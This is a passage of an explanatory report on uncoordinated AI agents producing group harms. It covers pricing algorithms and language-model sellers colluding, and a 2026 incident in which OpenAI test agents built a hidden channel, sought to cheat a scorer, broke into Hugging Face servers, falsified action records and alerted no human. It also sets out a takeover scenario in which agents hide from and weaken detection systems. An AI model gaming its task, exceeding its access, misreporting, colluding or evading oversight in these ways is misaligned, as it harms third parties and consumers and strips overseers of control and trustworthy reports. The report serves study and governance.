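Each program keeps a table with a row for every situation, which here means the two prices charged in the last period, and a column for every price it could charge next. With 15 possible prices, there are 225 situations and 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate, Q(s, a), of the present and future profit from charging price a in situation s. After the program charges a price, earns a profit π and arrives in a new situation s′, it updates one cell:

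new Q(s, a) = (1 – α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × highest Q in row s′]

The learning rate, α, determines how much one experience changes the estimate. The discount factor, δ, is the value of a profit in the next period relative to the same profit now. Calvano and colleagues mostly used 0.15 for α and 0.95 for δ.

Suppose both sellers charge a high price and earn 5 each per period. Continuing forever is worth 5/(1 – 0.95), or 100. A price cut earns 8 immediately but leads to low prices, a situation worth only 90, so the cut is worth 8 + 0.95 × 90, or 93.5. If the program's table values the cut at 100, one attempt lowers the estimate to about 99, and further attempts move it towards 93.5. The program then keeps its price high, though nothing in the table represents a rival or an agreement.

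To learn this, the program has to try prices that look bad. It chooses at random at first, then does so less and less often. Calvano and colleagues ended a session when neither program's preferred choices had changed for 100,000 periods. The programs couldn't communicate and began with no knowledge of the market, but the average profit gain was between 70% and 90%, depending on the settings. In the main version it was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

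They then forced one program to cut its price once, to see how the other would react. The competitive price in this market is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93. In a typical case:

1. Both sellers charge 1.78.
2. The researchers make one seller undercut the other for a single period.
3. In the next period, the other seller cuts its own price by about 13%, to 1.54. The first seller can now choose freely again, but it also charges a low price instead of going back to 1.78.
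4. Both prices climb gradually and are usually back where they started within five to seven periods.
5. The seller that undercut has lost 3–4% of its long-run profit.

Undercutting was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Programs with no memory of past prices couldn't punish a price cut, and their profits stayed close to the competitive level. This is good evidence that the threat of punishment kept prices high.

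The pattern can also recover when one of the sellers is replaced. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new opponents, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It then rose to slightly below its earlier level in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

### Whether real firms would get this far

The learning is extremely slow. With mid-range settings, it took an average of 850,000 periods, or about eight years if prices change every five minutes. Profits begin to rise much earlier, and a firm could train its program in a simulation first. But the experiment with new opponents suggests that practice against one rival is of limited use against another.

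Other economists doubt that the programs are colluding. Lee (2026) reviews this dispute in *Who Leads and Who Collects*. Abada and Lambin, and den Boer and colleagues, showed that prices can look collusive because the programs stopped experimenting before discovering that a lower price would earn more. Asker and colleagues found that the result depends on the program's design, especially on whether it also learns from the profits it would have made at other prices. The punishments that Calvano and colleagues observed partly answer the first criticism. The second is harder to answer because firms rarely disclose how their software works.

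People may also interfere with collusion by pricing algorithms. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), human participants could choose whether to use a pricing algorithm. Many adopted it, but there was only limited evidence that it made markets more collusive. Participants repeatedly overrode the algorithm or undercut its prices, which discouraged others from adopting it. A caveat in the study is that firms would probably adopt such software more readily if they believed it was collusive and profitable.

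### Language models as sellers

Language models can learn to price above the competitive level without years of practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing sellers in the same kind of market. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales, and was told to maximise long-run profit. The instructions didn't mention collusion or price wars, or say that the competitor was a computer. The agents' prices rose above the competitive level within a few dozen periods, which would be a month or two for a shop that changed its prices once a day.

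Small changes to the instructions had a large effect on profits. One version repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, and another stated that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but only the first brought profits close to those of a monopoly. A manager could easily write the first version without intending to fix prices.

Fish and colleagues also tested whether the agents' written concerns about price wars helped keep prices up. They rewound a run, replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars from another run, and let the agent continue. The agent then set substantially higher prices. An August 2026 version of the study reports similar overall results with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

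Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, found the same effect of wording with the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1, though the results were further from monopoly. A warning in the instructions lowered prices, but not to the competitive level. Charging the agents for the damages they could expect to pay brought prices close to that level.

The agents in these experiments all had similar aims, but real sellers may not. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) paired an agent that valued future profit with one instructed to care only about the current period. The short-sighted agent had no reason to avoid retaliation, so it undercut its rival, which made high prices harder to sustain.

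Using models from different companies protects less reliably against collusion. Lee simulated markets with four sellers, using cheap models from four providers, and tested every combination in which the sellers all used the same model, split evenly between two models, or each used a different one. Markets with only Claude sellers had a profit gain of 79%, compared with 72% for Gemini, 24% for DeepSeek and none for GPT. Mixed markets as a group were not significantly less collusive than uniform ones. Only markets with four different models were clearly less collusive than the average uniform market. Adding Gemini tended to raise the profit gain because it started with the highest prices, while Claude started lower and followed its rivals' prices down.

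The GPT result also shows a weakness of the profit gain as a measure. The GPT sellers earned no more than competitive sellers would have, although they weren't competing. Their prices had drifted above the monopoly level, so they lost customers. A regulator who looked only at profits would miss that customers were paying more than a monopolist would charge.

Lee used small models with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum, and more capable models might behave differently. But Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, China's largest second-hand marketplace, have already adopted generative AI pricing tools.

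### What happened at German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence from a real market. Germany requires petrol stations to report their prices, which gives both researchers and pricing software a detailed record. AI pricing software became widely available there in 2017, but no public list shows which stations bought it.

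Assad and colleagues therefore inferred adoption from behaviour. Clark and Ershov (2023), who co-wrote the study, describe the method in a summary of the version accepted for publication. The team looked for sudden changes in four measures: how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it responded to competitors, how it responded to changes in the oil price, and how it responded to changes in the local weather. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed sharply within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

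Stations that buy software may differ from those that don't. For example, a station whose profits were already rising might be more willing to pay for it. Assad and colleagues dealt with this by predicting each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since a decision at headquarters is less likely to depend on one station's circumstances.

On average, adoption raised a station's margin, the gap between its price and its costs, by about 15%. The effect depended on the local competition:

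| Local market | Effect on margins |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | No increase |
| Two or three stations, only some of which adopt | No increase |
| Two or three stations, all of which adopt | Almost 40% higher than where none adopt |

If a station's margin were 10 cents a litre, a 40% increase would add 4 cents, or €2 for a 50-litre tank.

The software seems to have raised margins by weakening competition, because a station with no rivals should also have benefited if the gain came only from better demand prediction. Where all the stations adopted the software, they also became more likely to cut prices immediately after a rival did, but no more likely to follow an increase. This resembles the punishments in Calvano and colleagues' experiment.

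Brown and MacKay's *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* offers a possible explanation that doesn't involve collusion. In its economic model, sellers that can change prices very quickly may all end up charging more, without punishing anybody. A slower rival knows that the faster one will undercut any price it sets, so it has less reason to set a low one. But in that model, prices can rise even when only one seller has the faster software, and they didn't in Germany's two- and three-station markets.

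The study's main weakness is that it infers which stations adopted the software. Random mistakes in classifying stations would probably make the effect look smaller than it is. But the end of a local price war could change both a station's pricing habits and its margin, and so be mistaken for software adoption. Using the brand's adoption rate helps here, unless the brand changed something else across its stations at the same time.

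The number of separate decision-makers is also unclear. Assad and colleagues couldn't tell whether neighbouring stations used the same program. Harrington (2024) notes that many stations across Germany adopted software from one supplier, a2i Systems. If two rivals used it, their programs might have learned to respond to each other, or the supplier's design might have coordinated them. Only the first would clearly be a case of limited agents producing a result without a central controller.

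### RealPage and the shared supplier

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords, who supply data such as their rents and occupancy rates. In 2022, tenants began suing RealPage and about 50 of the largest US apartment owners and managers. They allege that the software used confidential data from competing landlords to keep rents artificially high.

Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. Fisher (2025) describes the theory behind several such cases, in which competitors are the spokes and a pricing provider is the hub. The landlords send the provider private data and accept its prices, so they never have to speak to one another. The alleged result is higher rents and more empty flats.

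If the allegations are true, the removal test for a central controller gives a different result here than in Calvano and colleagues' experiment, because switching off RealPage would end both the recommendations and the data sharing. But landlords could reject a recommendation, so RealPage had less power than someone who could order them all to raise the rent.

No court has yet decided whether the tenants are right. On 15 October 2026, a federal judge in Tennessee approved settlements in which 41 landlords and managers will pay $359.9 million. These companies deny any wrongdoing, as the tenants' law firms acknowledge (Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld, 2026). Realtid's Swedish report, *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*, explains that the settlements don't cover RealPage and that the case against it and the remaining defendants continues, although Strupp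 (2026) treats the lawsuit as settled in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. Another agreement may come soon, since Law360's *Judge Rejects Updated AG Bid To Join RealPage Deal Talks* mentions negotiations that several states tried to join.

RealPage has separately settled with the US Justice Department, without admitting wrongdoing. WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active* reports that the company agreed to stop using confidential data from unrelated landlords to calculate rents. North Carolina is still pursuing its case. Washington, DC, was due to take RealPage and several landlords to trial in March 2027, but a judge has cancelled that date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

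The Justice Department's settlement shows that a hub makes enforcement easier, because one agreement with one company can change how software calculates rents for all its customers. If separate programs had learned to keep rents high by tracking public listings, regulators would have no shared data to ban and no obvious company to sue. Clark and Ershov point out that adopting such a program independently would not break competition law in most countries.

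### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Trading programs interact much faster than programs that set rents. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, below its opening level.

The US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructed the events in a joint report that September. Investors were already nervous about Greece's debts when a large investment fund started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, that tracked the US share market. The program was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time.

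High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts, quickly tried to sell them, and ended up passing the same contracts among themselves. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

The selling program sold more as trading volume rose, as if high volume meant there were plenty of buyers. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell 900 in the next. If the high-frequency traders then doubled the volume by passing contracts back and forth, it would sell 1,800, even though no new buyer had arrived. Prices kept falling until the exchange automatically paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Buyers came back, and the price began to recover. Some shares had briefly sold for a cent, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000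 trades.

The regulators' account may be incomplete. US prosecutors later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. The crash is still a good example of an accident caused by interaction between programs. No program was designed to crash the market, and none directed the others, but together they did damage within minutes. They had no lasting power over anyone, because a five-second pause broke the cycle.

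### What financial authorities say about AI traders

Regulators have a similar concern about newer AI programs, which might also be more alike. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading firms using similar models could take the same positions and all sell at once in a crisis. It also said that a model could learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely.

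The warnings became more frequent in 2026. The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, said in a June speech that agents responding in the same way to similar prompts "could amplify volatility in stress". The Bank is studying this herding with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, and is considering switches that would stop trading across the whole market. In July, the International Monetary Fund warned that many institutions may rely on similar models, data and cloud providers, according to BusinessToday's *AI could become the next financial shock*.

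In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's committee, also said that trading agents could collude (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The committee's assessment that month examined how agents at different institutions might interact (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*).

These are warnings about what could happen, not reports of a crash that AI agents have caused. Breeden said that investors still mostly use AI for lower-risk work such as research. But older kinds of machine learning are already common in trading. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, cites an estimate that trading based on machine learning accounts for 60–70% of the volume in US shares.

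Anand and colleagues tested the herding concern in a simulation where several AI investors held shares in a fund and had to decide whether to withdraw their money. Q-learning investors all withdrew, even when the fund's investments were sound. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", named after a cat that gets burned once and then avoids cold stoves too. An investor program that loses money by staying in the fund may stop choosing to stay, and so never learn that staying is usually profitable.

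In the simulation, investors based on language models never withdrew from a sound fund, but they were unpredictable when the fund's condition was middling. So agents can start a run on a fund without sharing a model or talking to one another, but the kind of AI they use makes a large difference. The simulation also supports the critics of Q-learning experiments, since programs that experiment too little can coordinate on a bad result.

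### Whether higher prices amount to control

Higher prices limit what people can do. A tenant who pays an extra $50 a month has $600 a year less to spend on everything else. Higher prices can also last much longer than a flash crash, because sellers have no reason to fix a problem that makes them money, and buyers can't see what the competitive price would have been.

But a pricing program sets only the price of a sale. The programs at two petrol stations can add €2 to the cost of a driver's tank of fuel, but they can't decide where she goes. Customers also limit how far prices can profitably rise, because some will stop buying, as with Lee's GPT sellers. This limit is much weaker for housing, since people can't easily go without a home. North Carolina alleges that landlords used RealPage to set rents for about a third of the one- and two-bedroom flats around Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham.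 If so, tenants there had fewer ways to avoid the software than most drivers do.

Owners can still take back control by turning the programs off, and governments can do so by changing the rules, although this may not work immediately. A government with the power to regulate a market may not know which rule will lower prices. Germany introduced a new regulation on fuel prices in 2026, and a study by the research institutes ZEW and DICE compared prices at about 15,000 stations in the two weeks before and after it took effect. Margins rose significantly, especially for petrol. However, two weeks is a short time, a war was disrupting the oil market, and the increase may have had nothing to do with software.

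Pricing software therefore has lasting influence over people. The German study is strong evidence of this influence outside the laboratory, but not of control that people can't reverse. High prices may also be a poor warning sign of such control. In Critch's Production Web scenario, for example, goods stay cheap while people lose control.

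## The OpenAI agents that organised themselves in 2026

In July 2026, a group of AI agents at OpenAI divided up work and made rules, whereas pricing programs only respond to one another. OpenAI was testing the agents separately and meant to isolate them, but about 1,200 found a shared channel and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Along the way, agents exploited software flaws and used exposed login details to get past restrictions and into other people's computers, and some falsified parts of the records of their actions.

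### What the investigators could see

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the group worked. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, with a copy of the channel and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. To check for missing transcripts, they picked 100 messages at random and matched 99 of them to an agent whose transcript they had.

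Wijk and colleagues had records of nearly all the activity on the channel, but many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far too much for them to read. Most of the reading was done by AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. These agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The investigators couldn't rule out that Sol had misled them on purpose. Their message counts are more reliable than their figures on what the agents in the incident were trying to do.

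OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, redacted some details and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased the rest. They say they marked every redaction that mattered to their conclusions. OpenAI published a technical report on the same day, covering a longer period. The two accounts agree on the main events, but neither is fully independent confirmation of the other, because both rely on OpenAI's data and OpenAI drew on the outside investigation.

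### A request for ideas

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each one, an agent has to use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Some exercises are impossible by mistake, because the specified weakness doesn't lead to the flag. ExploitGym's makers think 30–40% of the exercises have this flaw. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 exercises (22%) had never been solved by any model.

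On 7 July, OpenAI started running tens of thousands of agents on these exercises, each in its own closed-off environment. But they all got their software from the same internal library, and agents that were stuck began searching it for ways to cheat. One of them, which later called itself PHASEONE10841, found it could leave notes there. Seven hours later, late on 8 July, it concluded that its exercise was impossible and posted a request for ideas.

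Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. PHASEONE10841 didn't realise it had started this, and reasoned that many agents must have discovered messaging at once. It was partly right, because other agents had set up a less popular channel about five hours earlier. OpenAI puts the first entry at 16:01 UTC, about seven hours before the request, probably because it counts PHASEONE10841's test entries.

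Within an hour of the request, an agent proposed a way to work out any flag without doing the exercise, and another later confirmed that it worked. The agents could have passed by submitting these flags, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scoring program would check their records and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified weakness. OpenAI's version made no such check, but the agents spent the next several days trying to get around one, and attacked a company as part of that effort.

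### Dividing up the work

The agents used about half of their messages and files to share information or ideas, and a quarter to ask questions or make requests. Only about one in 20 was explicit coordination, such as claiming a job or telling others to wait. Agents with the same exercise found one another and formed what they called "exact task teams".

One such meeting changed how the whole group worked. About ten hours after the first request, an agent arrived with the same exercise as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget (the amount of work it could do before its run ended). Wijk and colleagues call it PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI redacted the rest of its name. It asked for PHASEONE10841's notes, received them and began assigning work to other agents. "We should build [a way to delegate], not own everything," it reasoned.

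Many of those agents passed work on to others. The attempt to learn how the scorer worked shows how this happened:

1. An agent called 49903 suggested an experiment that would send back information only after the agent running it had submitted its answer and stopped.
2. On 9 July, several agents near the end of their budgets tried it. They learned little, and interest faded.
3. PHASEONE[big] read their reports, put new agents in charge of the project and told them to recruit volunteers.
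4. Attempts on 10 July failed. Early the next day, the recruiters found a promising volunteer, and at least half a dozen other agents sent it technical help.
5. The volunteer's experiment revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer.

The agents also made rules for sharing equipment. They used HOLD to tell others to leave something alone and VETO to block a plan, and the "owner" of a resource decided who could use it. In one team, a shared file disappeared while its owner wasn't answering. A teammate had a copy but wasn't supposed to replace the file. The teammate looked up what the team had done in a similar case, announced a countdown and replaced the file when nobody objected, and the owner later thanked it.

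Wijk and colleagues found that agents often followed such rules sensibly, but the rules sometimes failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then took their silence as consent. Another found that somebody had changed its files despite a HOLD.

Some customs spread by imitation, much as names did in the conformity experiments. The first agent to set up a personal mailbox never received anything in it, but another agent had the same idea five hours later and others copied it. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posed as another, some agents began adding cryptographic signatures to their messages to prove who they were. By the end of the day, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages.

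### Agents that risked their own task

Some experiments could end an agent's run or ruin its chance of passing, so recruiters looked for agents with little budget left. They also approached agents that believed they were "poisoned", meaning that they had already seen a flag derived using the shortcut and thought the scorer would fail them for it whatever they did next.

One agent, KAM1196A, promised to run an experiment and then asked for two more hours to work on its exercise. A recruiter replied that it was poisoned anyway and that the result "saves hundreds". KAM1196A decided to run the experiment, although the investigators aren't certain that it did. Another volunteer tried to force its environment to restart and was not heard from again. Within ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test.

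In *Ajeya Cotra*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Cotra describes how agent 49903, which had proposed the scorer experiments, prepared a more ambitious one and then "chickened out". It had calculated that what the group would learn did not justify the risk to its own exercise.

The volunteers sacrificed less than Patel suggests when he compares them to soldiers who test an escape route for their comrades. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 2% chance of passing, and that an experiment has a 5% chance of helping 100 others to pass. It would give up 0.02 expected passes to gain 5 for the group, so it would volunteer even if it valued another agent's pass at only 1% of its own. Even so, the agents gave some weight to one another's success, which OpenAI hadn't asked them to do. Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of agents leaving the general work to others in order to concentrate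 on their own exercises.

### Joining the attack

Some agents thought Hugging Face might hold information about the scorer or previous attempts at their exercises. On 10 July, one of them found working login details and posted them, and early on 11 July it got data out of one of the company's servers. The share of agents taking part then rose from about 20% to over 90%. By OpenAI's count, agents eventually ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

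The 90% figure covers 533 agents that had been on the channel for at least four hours before the attack began. Some may have helped only briefly, and the AI classifier also counted supporting work, such as searching for login details. This is still a remarkable level of agreement among agents that were supposed to be working alone, but it isn't a clean measure of conformity, because the agents had just seen evidence that the attack was working. In the laboratory, agents followed a majority that had no such evidence.

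The analysis agents also examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most had several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
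| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the "collective" | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these labels closely, and the two most common reasons overlap. The two reports also differ most on the agents' reasons. OpenAI describes agents that were looking for solutions to their exercises, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that most were mainly trying to understand the scorer. The difference matters because a way to fool the scorer would have helped every agent, while a stolen solution helps only those with the same exercise.

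Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One decided to continue, reasoning that the exercise was impossible and noting "peers doing it". Wijk and colleagues found one that refused to take part. Another asked the group whether it could email a researcher for access to a dataset. It dropped the idea when a different agent vetoed it as a form of manipulation, even though these agents were already using a hacked computer. A search of all the transcripts found no agent that alerted a human, though between three and six considered it.

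### Whether anyone was in charge

PHASEONE[big], the obvious candidate for a central controller, had a lot of influence for one agent but fell well short of directing all the others. During its active periods it sent about 10% of all assignments, with its share falling from nearly 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July. Of 30 agents picked at random, nine had at some point received work that began with one of its assignments, often by way of other agents. The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 50%. PHASEONE[big] wasn't a main coordinator of the attack, and most agents in the table joined the attack without being assigned to it.

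The group also survived changes of leadership. PHASEONE10841 handed its work to PHASEONE[big], and other agents later coordinated the attack. The clearest evidence that no particular agent was necessary predates the group. On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note in the same software library asking for a missing file. Others found it and built up a channel of their own. Their activity crashed the library on 4 July, and two days later OpenAI switched to a new copy, which erased every message.

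Within a day of the tests restarting, new agents had built another channel. They had never seen the old messages and had no member of the earlier group to lead them. Critch would call this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that continues whichever agents carry it out. But the exercises and a shared library were still there, and the model behind most of the new agents had been in training while the first channel existed, so it may have kept the habit of looking for such channels.

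At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large number of agents stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside the group shut them down. By early that day, all eleven agents that the AI analysis had identified as the main coordinators of the attack were gone, and activity fell sharply. It is hard to tell whether losing the coordinators caused the drop, because the group had also lost many ordinary members and the attack had produced little that helped with the scorer. A new coordinator was at work on 13 July, the day Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out.

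Leadership mattered, since the scorer experiments had faded until PHASEONE[big] revived them. But the leaders came from within the group, and others could take over from them. The outcome wasn't in anybody's original instructions either. OpenAI had told each agent to use only the specified weakness in its own exercise, and had said nothing about forming a group or attacking a company. The group therefore passes the three tests for having no central controller, although it is uncertain how well it would have survived losing all its coordinators at once.

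The case for calling this group an agent is also stronger than it was for the hiring screens. The group kept a shared record, replaced its coordinators and changed its plans when they failed. By List's standard, a group is an agent if we need to treat it as one to make sense of what it did. Most of this group's behaviour doesn't meet that standard, because nearly every member was trying to pass an exercise and had an obvious reason to pool information. The risky experiments are the best evidence that the group was an agent, because they helped the group to the disadvantage of a member. But even these make sense without a group agent if each member gave a little weight to how the others did.

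### Why the agents worked together

OpenAI attributes the incident to an unusual combination of impossible exercises, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their tasks. It has strong evidence for the first cause. Only 22% of the exercises had never been solved, but these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the channel, so an unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

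Persistence probably mattered too. About 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to keep working on difficult problems. Agents were also more likely to use the channel when OpenAI let them reason for longer. However, that may be due to opportunity rather than persistence, because an agent that runs for longer has more time to find a channel by chance.

OpenAI had also trained the model to work with other agents. In interviews described by the newsletter Understanding AI, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the company sometimes trains models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages and encourages them to achieve goals together. Brown called this "a very difficult thing to train". Earlier models had learned to reason alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning.

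In ordinary use, OpenAI's models can start a few helper agents and communicate with them through an official tool. After the incident, the company reviewed its training records and found rare cases where agents had improvised a channel even though the tool was switched off, and training had rewarded them for it. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly steady, but more serious cases, such as passing on data that agents weren't meant to share, rose sharply. This training history is the most direct explanation for why an agent with an impossible exercise would think of asking other agents for help.

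Nearly all the agents were copies of one model. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed to contain far too little context, and suggest that being so alike may have helped. The agents resemble Sheckley's watchbirds in being so alike. They are a poor example of patchwork AGI because they divided up work without having different abilities to begin with.

Nobody has tested these explanations separately. Doing so would take one experiment that gave the same model only solvable exercises, another that mixed models from different companies, and a third that used a model with no training in teamwork. OpenAI has restricted access to the research model, and the investigators couldn't run it. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part, so the behaviour wasn't unique to one model, but they made up only about 5% of the attackers and may have been following the others.

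Many of these agents were looking for ways to cheat before they met, so the incident doesn't show that well-aligned agents can form a misaligned group. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. The group added scale, because agents could build on one another's discoveries and run experiments that were impossible for an agent on its own.

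Companies have good reasons to keep training agents to cooperate. In September, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow equations, in a few days. Brown attributed less than 10% of the result to teamwork and the rest to the underlying model. The main benefit of a large group may be speed. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, uses a formula in which N agents work N<sup>λ</sup> times as fast as one. He puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which is similar to estimates for human teams. A hundred agents would then be 10 to 25 times as fast as one. Groups may sometimes do more than save time, since researchers at Microsoft and Berkeley have found a task that a team could finish but a single agent never did.

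### Civilisation or security failure

Patel writes that "three consecutive secret AI civilizations" arose at OpenAI. The first used the channel that OpenAI erased on 6 July, and the second attacked Hugging Face. The third appeared on 19 July, when agents based on a different internal model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to part of OpenAI's systems.

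Other writers think this language is excessive. Haldar's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack* calls the incident a systems problem more than an alignment problem. Haldar agrees with the neuroscientist Anil Seth that Patel makes the agents sound too human, and would prefer an account closer to a plane crash report. Venkatesh Rao describes a similar split between people who see the beginnings of a machine civilisation and security experts who see badly isolated software and exposed passwords.

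The security explanation explains well how the agents got out. OpenAI had switched off safeguards it uses in its products, to measure what the models could do. In its early tests after the incident, restoring the usual instructions and software made agents over 100 times less likely to break into systems outside their task. But poor isolation doesn't explain why hundreds of agents divided up the work, or why none of them told a human. Training, which is an alignment problem, explains that behaviour better.

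"Civilisation" is too strong a word for what passed from one group to the next. The second group inherited no messages from the first, only whatever habits the model had learned. The third group did use what the second had left behind, and that inheritance is real and worrying. Still, most of these agents existed for a few days at most, and nearly everything they built was meant to help them pass a test.

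In *Import AI 471*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, worries that AI systems coordinate both better and much faster than people. The speed is hard to dispute, since hundreds of agents changed course within hours. The evidence that they coordinate better is weaker, because these agents overwrote one another's work, didn't find a general way to fool the scorer during the period investigated, and didn't discover that their first solution would have worked.

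Cotra took the most alarming view of the three investigators' findings. She wrote in August that the incident felt "more than 50%" of the way from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover, by which she meant how far the behaviour had come, not a probability. She thought agents would probably be able to keep a hidden group running inside an AI company within about six months. Such a group could then bring in newer models, weaken the systems meant to detect it and gradually gain control of the company's research.

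The July agents had already done some of what Cotra's scenario describes, including working in large numbers and breaking into their developer's systems. But they made little effort to hide from people, and they had no secure way to keep running after OpenAI ended the tests. Hiding and continuing to run may be the hardest parts of the scenario. Cotra would reply that the agents were concentrating on an automated scorer and weren't trying to do either, and that a group that set out to deceive people might do much better.

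The agents never gained lasting power over anyone. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July, and OpenAI stopped the tests and closed the channel a week later. OpenAI could have acted sooner, since a team there had noticed agents using the first channel in late May. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to agents communicating through that channel, and decided that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it. The company could have shut the agents down at any time, but the people able to do so didn't understand what the agents were doing. The law also has gaps when nobody has ordered an attack.

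## Proposals for governing groups of agents

OpenAI could stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face because it owned all of them. If 700 companies had each owned one, no single company could have shut down the group, and Hugging Face would have had to work out which companies to sue. Proposals for governing such groups mostly try to change the conditions in which the agents operate. Some would redesign the markets where agents trade, some would give agents separate roles so that they check one another, and some would change what the law requires of their owners.

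Pricing agents are a good test of these proposals because companies already use them and they can cause harm that nobody intends. Suppose four rival shops sell the same kettle online, and each tells its own agent to maximise profit. Competition would bring the price down to €40, but the agents learn to respond to any price cut with another, so none of them cuts and the price stays at €46. If the shops sell 10,000 kettles a month in total, customers overpay by €60,000. A remedy needs someone who can detect the overpricing and someone who can stop it, without putting shops that follow the rules at a disadvantage.

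### The problem of many hands

When many people each contribute a little to a harm, it can be hard to hold any of them responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article about government officials. Tomašev and colleagues expect the same problem in large groups of agents, where it is difficult to trace what each agent contributed.

Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened but for what the defendant did. This is close to the removal test for a central controller, so a lawsuit can fail when the group passes that test. Nearly all of the 700 companies could truthfully say that the attack would have gone ahead without their agent. An essay in Social Europe similarly argues that courts look for a chain of cause and effect from one person's action to the harm, but among agents the cause may be spread over thousands of interactions.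 The user, the company that deployed the agent, the model's developer and whoever designed its rewards could all be partly responsible.

Andrea Baronchelli, who worked on the naming-game experiments, uses terms from Thomas Hobbes to describe the gap in *Who governs the swarm?* (2026). For Hobbes, an "actor" who makes a deal on someone else's authority binds that person, the "author". Baronchelli points out that every deal an agent makes can have an author in this sense, but the going rate that emerges from all the deals has none. Each shop authorised its own price of €46 for a kettle, for example, but nobody authorised €46 as the going rate.

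The people who pay may not notice, either. Baronchelli describes a marketplace that Anthropic ran in December 2025, in which Claude agents traded belongings for 69 employees. In two simulated runs, the same broken folding bike sold for $38 when a weaker model represented the seller and $65 when a stronger one did. People with the weaker agent rated their deals about as fair as others rated theirs. They couldn't see the deal they had missed, and kettle buyers can't either.

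### Rules that test one model at a time

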